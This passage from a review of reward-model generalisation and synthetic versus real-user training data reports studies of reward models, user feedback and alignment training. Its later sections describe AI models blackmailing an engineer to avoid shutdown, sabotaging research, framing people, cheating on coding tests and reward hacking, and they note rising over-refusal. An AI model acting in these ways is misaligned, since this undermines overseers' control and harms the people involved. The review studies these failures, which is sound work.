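To isolate prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same group of annotators had compared. The explicit reward model ranked the news summaries more accurately. Lin and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart but don't give the exact values.

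They do report results for a broader change, in which prompts, responses and annotators could all differ. They trained three language models as reward models on three datasets and tested each on five other datasets. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and training dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
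| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7 | 63.5 |

The two kinds of reward model were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit kind was 2.8 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. In comparisons of individual runs, it was better 52% of the time on familiar data and 95% on unfamiliar data. Both kinds lost more than 10 points on unfamiliar data, so choosing the explicit kind recovers only a small part of the loss.

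Some datasets may be harder to rank than others, so it is fairer to compare reward models on the same test. The next table compares explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B in this way. Arena consists of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, with users' own votes, and HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Training data | UltraFeedback test | Arena test | HH test |
|---|---|---|---|
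| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 74.1 | 54.2 |
| HH | 63.9 | 67.4 | 70.4 |

On Arena's user prompts, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback was as accurate as the one trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback contains many synthetic prompts and its preferences come from GPT-4, so a reward model can rank responses for real users without learning from their prompts or votes. UltraFeedback is also several times larger than Arena, which may have made up for its data matching Arena's less closely. On UltraFeedback, the reward model trained on Arena was more than 11 points less accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback.

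Reward models trained on the other two datasets did little better than chance on HH. HH annotators often had to choose the less harmful response, so the poor results may be due to different preferences as much as to unfamiliar prompts.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers an explanation for the gap between explicit and implicit reward models. Its theory and experiments indicate that implicit reward models depend more on superficial cues in the exact wording. For example, "I've cut it to half a page" and "Here's a version half as long" may have similar internal representations, and so similar explicit scores. Their implicit scores may still differ, because these are computed from the probabilities of particular words, which training may have changed by different amounts.

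The implicit reward's weakness doesn't necessarily make DPO a poor choice for new prompts, because ranking two given summaries is a different task from writing one. Karouzos and colleagues studied the same transfer from Reddit to news, and Llama models trained with DPO and GRPO won almost equal shares of comparisons on news.

The weakness matters more if a developer uses the implicit reward to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, then running two more rounds of DPO on a different prompt set. In these rounds, either an explicit or an implicit reward model chose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after the first stage to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. A gap of 2.8 points on 805 prompts is only modest evidence, though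 it agrees with the accuracy tests.

### Tests on new user prompts

Familiar test prompts can make a reward model look better than it is. Many of RewardBench's pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which developers also use to test their language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training.

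Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a new test, *RewardBench 2*, to avoid this problem. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations that WildChat users had agreed to share. Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. They also filtered the prompts for quality and topic, so the set doesn't represent ordinary traffic. On most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

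Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the drop doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts, because the format and tasks also changed. If a reward model prefers the right response to any single wrong one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it beats three wrong responses only $0.9^3=73\%$ of the time. Going from one wrong response to three could therefore lower the score by 17 points on its own. Malik and colleagues also chose harder tasks. The best reward model averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

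Some evidence suggests that developers had tuned reward models to the old test. Scores on the old and new versions of the test agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained.

The new scores predicted results well when the reward model only had to choose among existing responses. Across 113 reward models, their correlation with best-of-16 performance on seven benchmarks was 0.87. The scores predicted the results of PPO training less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a DPO model trained on comparable data.

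The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the rest of the training. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork preference dataset but PPO used prompts from the Tülu preference dataset. They dropped even more when the reward model was built on a different version of Llama from the model being trained, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. The two preference datasets differ in more than their prompts, so the drop between them doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompts.

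Best-of-16 is probably safer because it stays close to the starting checkpoint and can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before. PPO has no such limit, and at the KL weight of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, overestimating a response's reward by 0.2 can multiply its odds by about 55.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add **new labels on the target prompts**. In the MuseD study, adding logic comparisons to the reward model's training data and logic prompts to PPO raised the share of correct conclusions from 57.3% to 69.8%. A program produced these labels, which isn't possible for tasks like writing a cover letter. The general data was also essential, because when Li and colleagues trained the reward model and ran PPO on logic data alone, the MuseD score was only 49.2% and the public average 19.9%.

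Users' labels can also introduce preferences that a developer doesn't want. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, and its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. They infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. PPO with a reward model trained on the same votes lowered safety less, to 79.4.

Broader preference data improves scores on reward-model benchmarks more reliably than it improves the final language model. Malik and colleagues found that combining the Skywork and Tülu datasets raised the average RewardBench 2 score for every base model they tried. When Ivison and colleagues trained 13B reward models, using a mix of six datasets raised the RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the overall average of the language model trained with PPO fell by 0.6.

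Larger reward models help most where scoring is difficult. With UltraFeedback data, increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 and raised GSM8K after PPO from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. In Sun and colleagues' work, however, the 70B model kept even less of its online gain than the 8B one. Their 70B reward model also used a different training objective, so the two results don't isolate the effect of size.

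**Ensembles** combine several separately trained reward models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. A response then earns a high reward only if every model gives it a high score, which protects against errors that one model makes alone. Ensembles can't correct an error that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same data. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensembles reduce but don't eliminate the exploitation of reward-model errors.

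Robust objectives have achieved less so far. In experiments by Mandal and colleagues, the best robust reward model gained 0.6 points on RewardBench, and protecting against a wider range of distribution shifts lowered its score sharply.

Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model and applying it to one's own starting checkpoint, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers who can afford human labels run several rounds of offline training and collect new preferences on the current model's responses each time. This avoids a learned reward model, but each round needs more labels.

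A developer can also check for the problem before a long training run by having people compare pairs of responses to recent user prompts and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The same check on synthetic prompts would show whether the reward model does worse on real ones. Repeating the check with responses from partway through training would help catch errors that appear only after the language model has changed.

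## Evidence from real users and from reports on deployed assistants

In the experiments so far, language models scored most of the responses, so training on synthetic data could raise the models' scores more than people's ratings. A study of personalised answers tested this by training a model on synthetic users and then asking real people which answers they preferred.

### Training on synthetic users and testing on people

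In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to infer a user's tastes from a few choices. The model sees several pairs of responses, with the user's favourite in each pair marked, followed by a new question. For example, if the user chose a quiet dinner over a rooftop party for their birthday, the model might suggest photography when asked for a new hobby. The researchers used IPO, a method related to DPO, to train the model to favour the response that user would prefer.

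Every user in the training data was synthetic. Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 short descriptions of people with different ages, genders and locations, and GPT-4o wrote questions for them to ask. Several models answered each question from different viewpoints, and a model then chose between the answers on each person's behalf. The first descriptions often lacked the detail needed for consistent choices. If a description didn't mention diet, the labelling model might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. GPT-4o therefore added details until the choices became consistent, which reduced their entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 (a coin toss has an entropy of 0.69).

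The human test used 11 questions and 50 participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. Participants first chose between paired responses, and these choices became the model's examples. They then compared the model's personalised answers to new questions with another model's answers. They preferred the personalised answer in 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama model and 72.3% of comparisons with an SFT model trained on the same range of viewpoints.

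The win rate over the original model was 82.6% with synthetic users, or 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user, but 68.2% with real users. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because real people are less consistent than the synthetic users, whose descriptions had been revised for consistency.

Singh and colleagues call the human study preliminary. Their significance test gives a very small p-value, but it treats every judgment as independent, and one person's choices are likely to resemble each other. Eleven questions are also a small sample of what people ask. More importantly, the participants didn't write their own prompts, so the study is evidence about synthetic preferences but not about how the model would handle what real users write, such as a pasted document or a three-word request. The study didn't include a model trained on real people's preferences, so it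 can't be used to calculate how much of the gain from real preferences is kept when synthetic ones replace them.

Stanford's HumanLM project had less success with synthetic data, but its models simulate users instead of assisting them. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua, describes training two models with GRPO to write replies to Reddit posts. One model learned from 10,000 replies written by a language model and the other from about 10,000 written by people. The reward was BERTScore, which measures the similarity between generated and reference replies by comparing their embeddings. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely changed on the human ones.

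One post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. Models agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while people mocked the poster, wrote about their feelings, or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege. Wu and Khatua also measured the probability that another model, Qwen3-8B, assigned to model and human replies. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as probable as Qwen's own, but the human replies were less probable and much more varied.

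Wu and Khatua conclude that improvements on synthetic data may not transfer to real users. Their reward curves don't test this directly, because each comes from a separate model trained on one kind of reply, human or synthetic. The curves show that human replies are harder to learn from. Some of that difficulty is unavoidable, because a post doesn't reveal whether the reference reply will be angry or sarcastic. The prompts were also Reddit posts in both cases, so only the replies differed.

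The two results are compatible because choosing which of two answers suits a person is much easier than reproducing what that person would write. A generator of synthetic prompts has the harder task of writing as users do, and it may leave out the same kinds of message that the simulated Reddit users did. Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data as seeds, which is also how CoT-Self-Instruct makes its prompts.

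### Learning from what users type next

A conversation with a real user can contain the user's judgment of a response as well as a prompt. For example, a user who answers a draft with "no, shorter, and I never said I was passionate about logistics" has pointed out at least two faults. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on this kind of feedback from WildChat.

Such feedback is rare. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a classifier labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Peng and colleagues had a model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction and discarded those that remained neutral. This left about 186,000 examples, labelled from 1 (rejection of the response) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Relevant follow-up questions counted as mild approval (level 3).

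WildChat users mostly see one response at a time, so their feedback doesn't come as comparisons. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to predict the probability that satisfaction exceeds each level, and added up the results:

$$R(x)=1+P(y>1\mid x)+P(y>2\mid x)+P(y>3\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation with its latest response, and $y$ is the level of satisfaction. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

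Complaints can be misleading because users also complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, their four-billion-parameter reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Raw user feedback made the reward model more likely to accept unsafe answers, but the correction seems to have made it favour refusals too much.

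The eight-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, it had the highest score, 69.7, while the best conventional model scored 62.8. This may be because users often complain about long answers that are wrong.

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. The average covers six benchmarks, including maths and general knowledge.

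| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO, WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online DPO, ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online DPO, WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Offline DPO brought almost no improvement, but online DPO raised the average by 4.5 points. Peng and colleagues suspect response shift. The online run also chose the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, compared with four in the offline run. Offline training worked well for the same model in the CoT-Self-Instruct experiments, which used a different reward model and 64 responses per prompt.

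The DPO prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, a public collection of instructions, rather than from WildChat, so users contributed only the judgments. The result suggests that a developer can use live conversations to improve the reward model even if the training prompts come from elsewhere.

Other groups have also used live feedback. According to Peng and colleagues, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses complaints to rewrite the responses that caused them, then trains with DPO on the original and rewritten versions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether a user is satisfied and combines it with other reward models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses the feedback for SFT, though its subtitle describes it as "noisy as a learning signal".

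All of these methods learn most from the users who give the most feedback. They get no complaint from a user who gives up after a bad answer, and they rarely get a thank you for a good one. WildChat also over-represents people who were willing to publish their conversations in return for free access, so it probably excludes much confidential work. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations. When they held the amount of data constant, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users were consistently better, so developers might benefit from limiting how much any one user contributes.

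### Reinforcement learning on synthetic dilemmas at OpenAI

Deployed assistants also face situations that ordinary chat logs rarely cover, such as working through a company's email with access to tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported on whether good behaviour carries over to such situations from quite different training material. Neither report compares real user prompts with synthetic ones, but much of the added training material is synthetic, so the reports show how much such material can affect behaviour in situations unlike those it covers.

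In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI with synthetic conversations. The baseline used only the standard data and the same amount of computing. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains, such as health and law. The reward depended on a rubric for each conversation, which set out what a good response should do and avoid. The method was therefore reinforcement learning against written criteria, not training on preferences between pairs of responses.

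In one test prompt, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, asks only for calm films to watch. The baseline model recommended five films. As intended, the model trained on beneficial traits warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, advised the user to see a doctor or pharmacist, and suggested films for someone already on a supervised plan.

On new synthetic conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, or 20.1 points. The table shows the results on evaluations built independently of the training data. The third row follows from the first two.

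| Training conversations | Evaluations | Number improved | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All 53 | 44 | +9.1 |
| All domains | 16 based on production traffic | 14 | +3.6 |
| All domains | The other 37 | 30 | +11.5 |
| Health only | 19 outside health | 17 | +11.3 |

The gain on prompts from production traffic was less than a third of the gain on the other evaluations. This fits the idea that training on synthetic prompts helps real users less than synthetic tests suggest. But the evaluations also measure different behaviours, and some leave less room for improvement than others, so the difference in prompts may not be the cause.

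The health-only result is better evidence of transfer because the training conversations and the tests had no subject in common. For example, some tests used coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, and the share of cases in which the model did not cheat rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This transfer is wider than in the studies of harm categories and reasoning domains, perhaps because honesty matters in both medical advice and code.

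Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the synthetic conversations but replaced the rubrics with a general reward for helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the original reward produced significant gains on seven, so the prompts alone were not enough. Changing the reward made a much larger difference here than changing the prompts did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who held the judge fixed.

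Refusals explain some, but not most, of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, a real drawback for ordinary users, and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average.

### Advice, documents and tools at Anthropic

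Anthropic's work began with a failure in a fictional test, in which an assistant reading a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. A longer report with the same title, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training was preference training on ordinary chats without tools. This was enough for chat but did not fully transfer to agentic settings, where the model acts through tools.

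Kutasov and colleagues first tried supervised training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | About 30 million | 15% |
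| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions and ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice chats gave the same result as training on the largest set, with one twenty-eighth of the data, although the chats resembled the tests much less. In the chats, the model only advises a user who faces a dilemma, while in the tests it has to decide what to do itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

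The quality of the responses explains much of this. A model wrote and revised the prompts, and later rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 2% when the prompts were not revised, which is within the margin of error, but 19% when the responses were not rewritten. A developer who compared these advice chats with another dataset would therefore be mostly wrong to credit the prompts.

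Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from their ordinary training to select responses to the test-like scenarios. This worked even worse than keeping the responses with good actions. They think the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. Reward models had a similar problem with unfamiliar maths prompts.

The result in the report most relevant to the choice of prompts comes from a separate reinforcement learning experiment that changed only the prompts' context. The original training environments were chats with harmful requests, usually without a system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation). Kutasov and colleagues added varied system prompts and tool descriptions to some of these environments. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were no help with the requests. Misaligned behaviour on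 the three tests still fell slightly but significantly faster than with the original environments.

Both companies also trained models on documents, which is further from preference training because the documents contain no user requests. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

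OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training of an assistant. In this stage, one model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems choose the right action. A second was trained on 230,000 documents in which they choose the wrong one, and a third had no midtraining. All three were then trained on reasoning, maths and coding, without any safety training.

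On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the first two scored about the same, and at least as high as the third. On one chat test, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. On agentic tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

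Lack of data probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's documents had so little effect. They contained 340 million tokens, while 14 million tokens of stories had a clear effect in one of Anthropic's experiments. Many of Anthropic's documents described the assistant that the model would later become, while OpenAI's described other, fictional systems. OpenAI also left out safety training, which might have built on what the model learned from the documents. Because the experiments differed in both ways, the two results don't show which difference mattered.

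### The argument for a wider range of prompts

No developer can write a training prompt for every situation an assistant will meet, so the model has to generalise, and it can generalise from the wrong feature. Suppose every prompt used to train honesty is a polite medical question. The model could learn to be honest in general, or to be honest only about medicine when someone asks politely. Both would fit the training data equally well. Adding a rude question about a car repair would help, as would a task where the model has to report its own failed test.

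Singh and colleagues make a similar argument for their synthetic users, borrowed from robotics. A robot trained in many simulated rooms with different lighting and surfaces is more likely to work well in a real room, because only the useful regularities hold in all of them. For prompts, this means varying both the decisions the model faces and incidental features such as tone, length, layout and available tools. Anthropic's experiment with unused tools helped even though it varied only the incidental features.

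When the amount of training is fixed, including more kinds of prompt leaves fewer examples of each, which can reduce performance. In the invented example of requests and questions, the even mix did worse on each test than the mix designed for that test. OpenAI's 5% and Anthropic's 3 million tokens suggest that the loss in performance can be small for traits that apply almost everywhere. It may be larger for skills such as tax law or a company's house style.

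The main objection to synthetic prompts is that a model may learn to behave well only where the context resembles its training. Synthetic prompts share unintended features, such as complete sentences, tidy dilemmas and invented company names, and a model can learn to behave carefully when these are present. If the test prompts have the same features, the model does well on them, but its behaviour with real users may hardly change. More prompts from the same generator wouldn't solve this, because they would share those features too.

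Some of Anthropic's results support the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a test of research sabotage when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the familiar name, which should be irrelevant.

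The case for breadth still holds, but the objection affects which prompts are worth adding. Fragments and pasted documents from real users would make the cues that synthetic prompts share less consistent across the training data, as would prompts from a second generator that writes differently. A developer can also reserve one whole kind of context for testing, such as all conversations that involve tools. Testing on a random tenth of the same synthetic prompts would not detect the problem.

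### How much weight self-reported results can bear

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed the training, chose the tests and reported the results. Many of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't check whether they share features with the training data. Comparisons within one report are more reliable than the final scores, because both models are given the same tests. For example, OpenAI's comparison of two rewards for the same conversations doesn't depend on whether the tests represent real use.

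Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores don't show which change was responsible, because the company also improved its data and rewards in other ways over the same period. They are also weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios.

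The error bars in Jagadeesh and colleagues' main results cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. All 53 evaluations compare the same pair of models, so an unusually good or bad run would affect many of them at once.

Prompts from production traffic also don't guarantee a representative test. OpenAI describes one evaluation that uses ChatGPT conversations chosen because they reliably led models to deceive. Another model then checks the new model's reasoning for deception. The prompts are worded realistically, but the test doesn't measure how often users encounter deception or whether they are happier with the new model. None of these company reports includes an experiment in which users compare the old and new assistants.

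Both companies published unfavourable findings, including the increase in refusals and the weak effect of OpenAI's documents, so they are less likely to have reported only successes. Results can still change with the setup. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models that had trained on synthetic documents and learned to cheat in coding environments became misaligned more broadly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment without such documents, in which models learned to cheat but hardly misbehaved in other ways.
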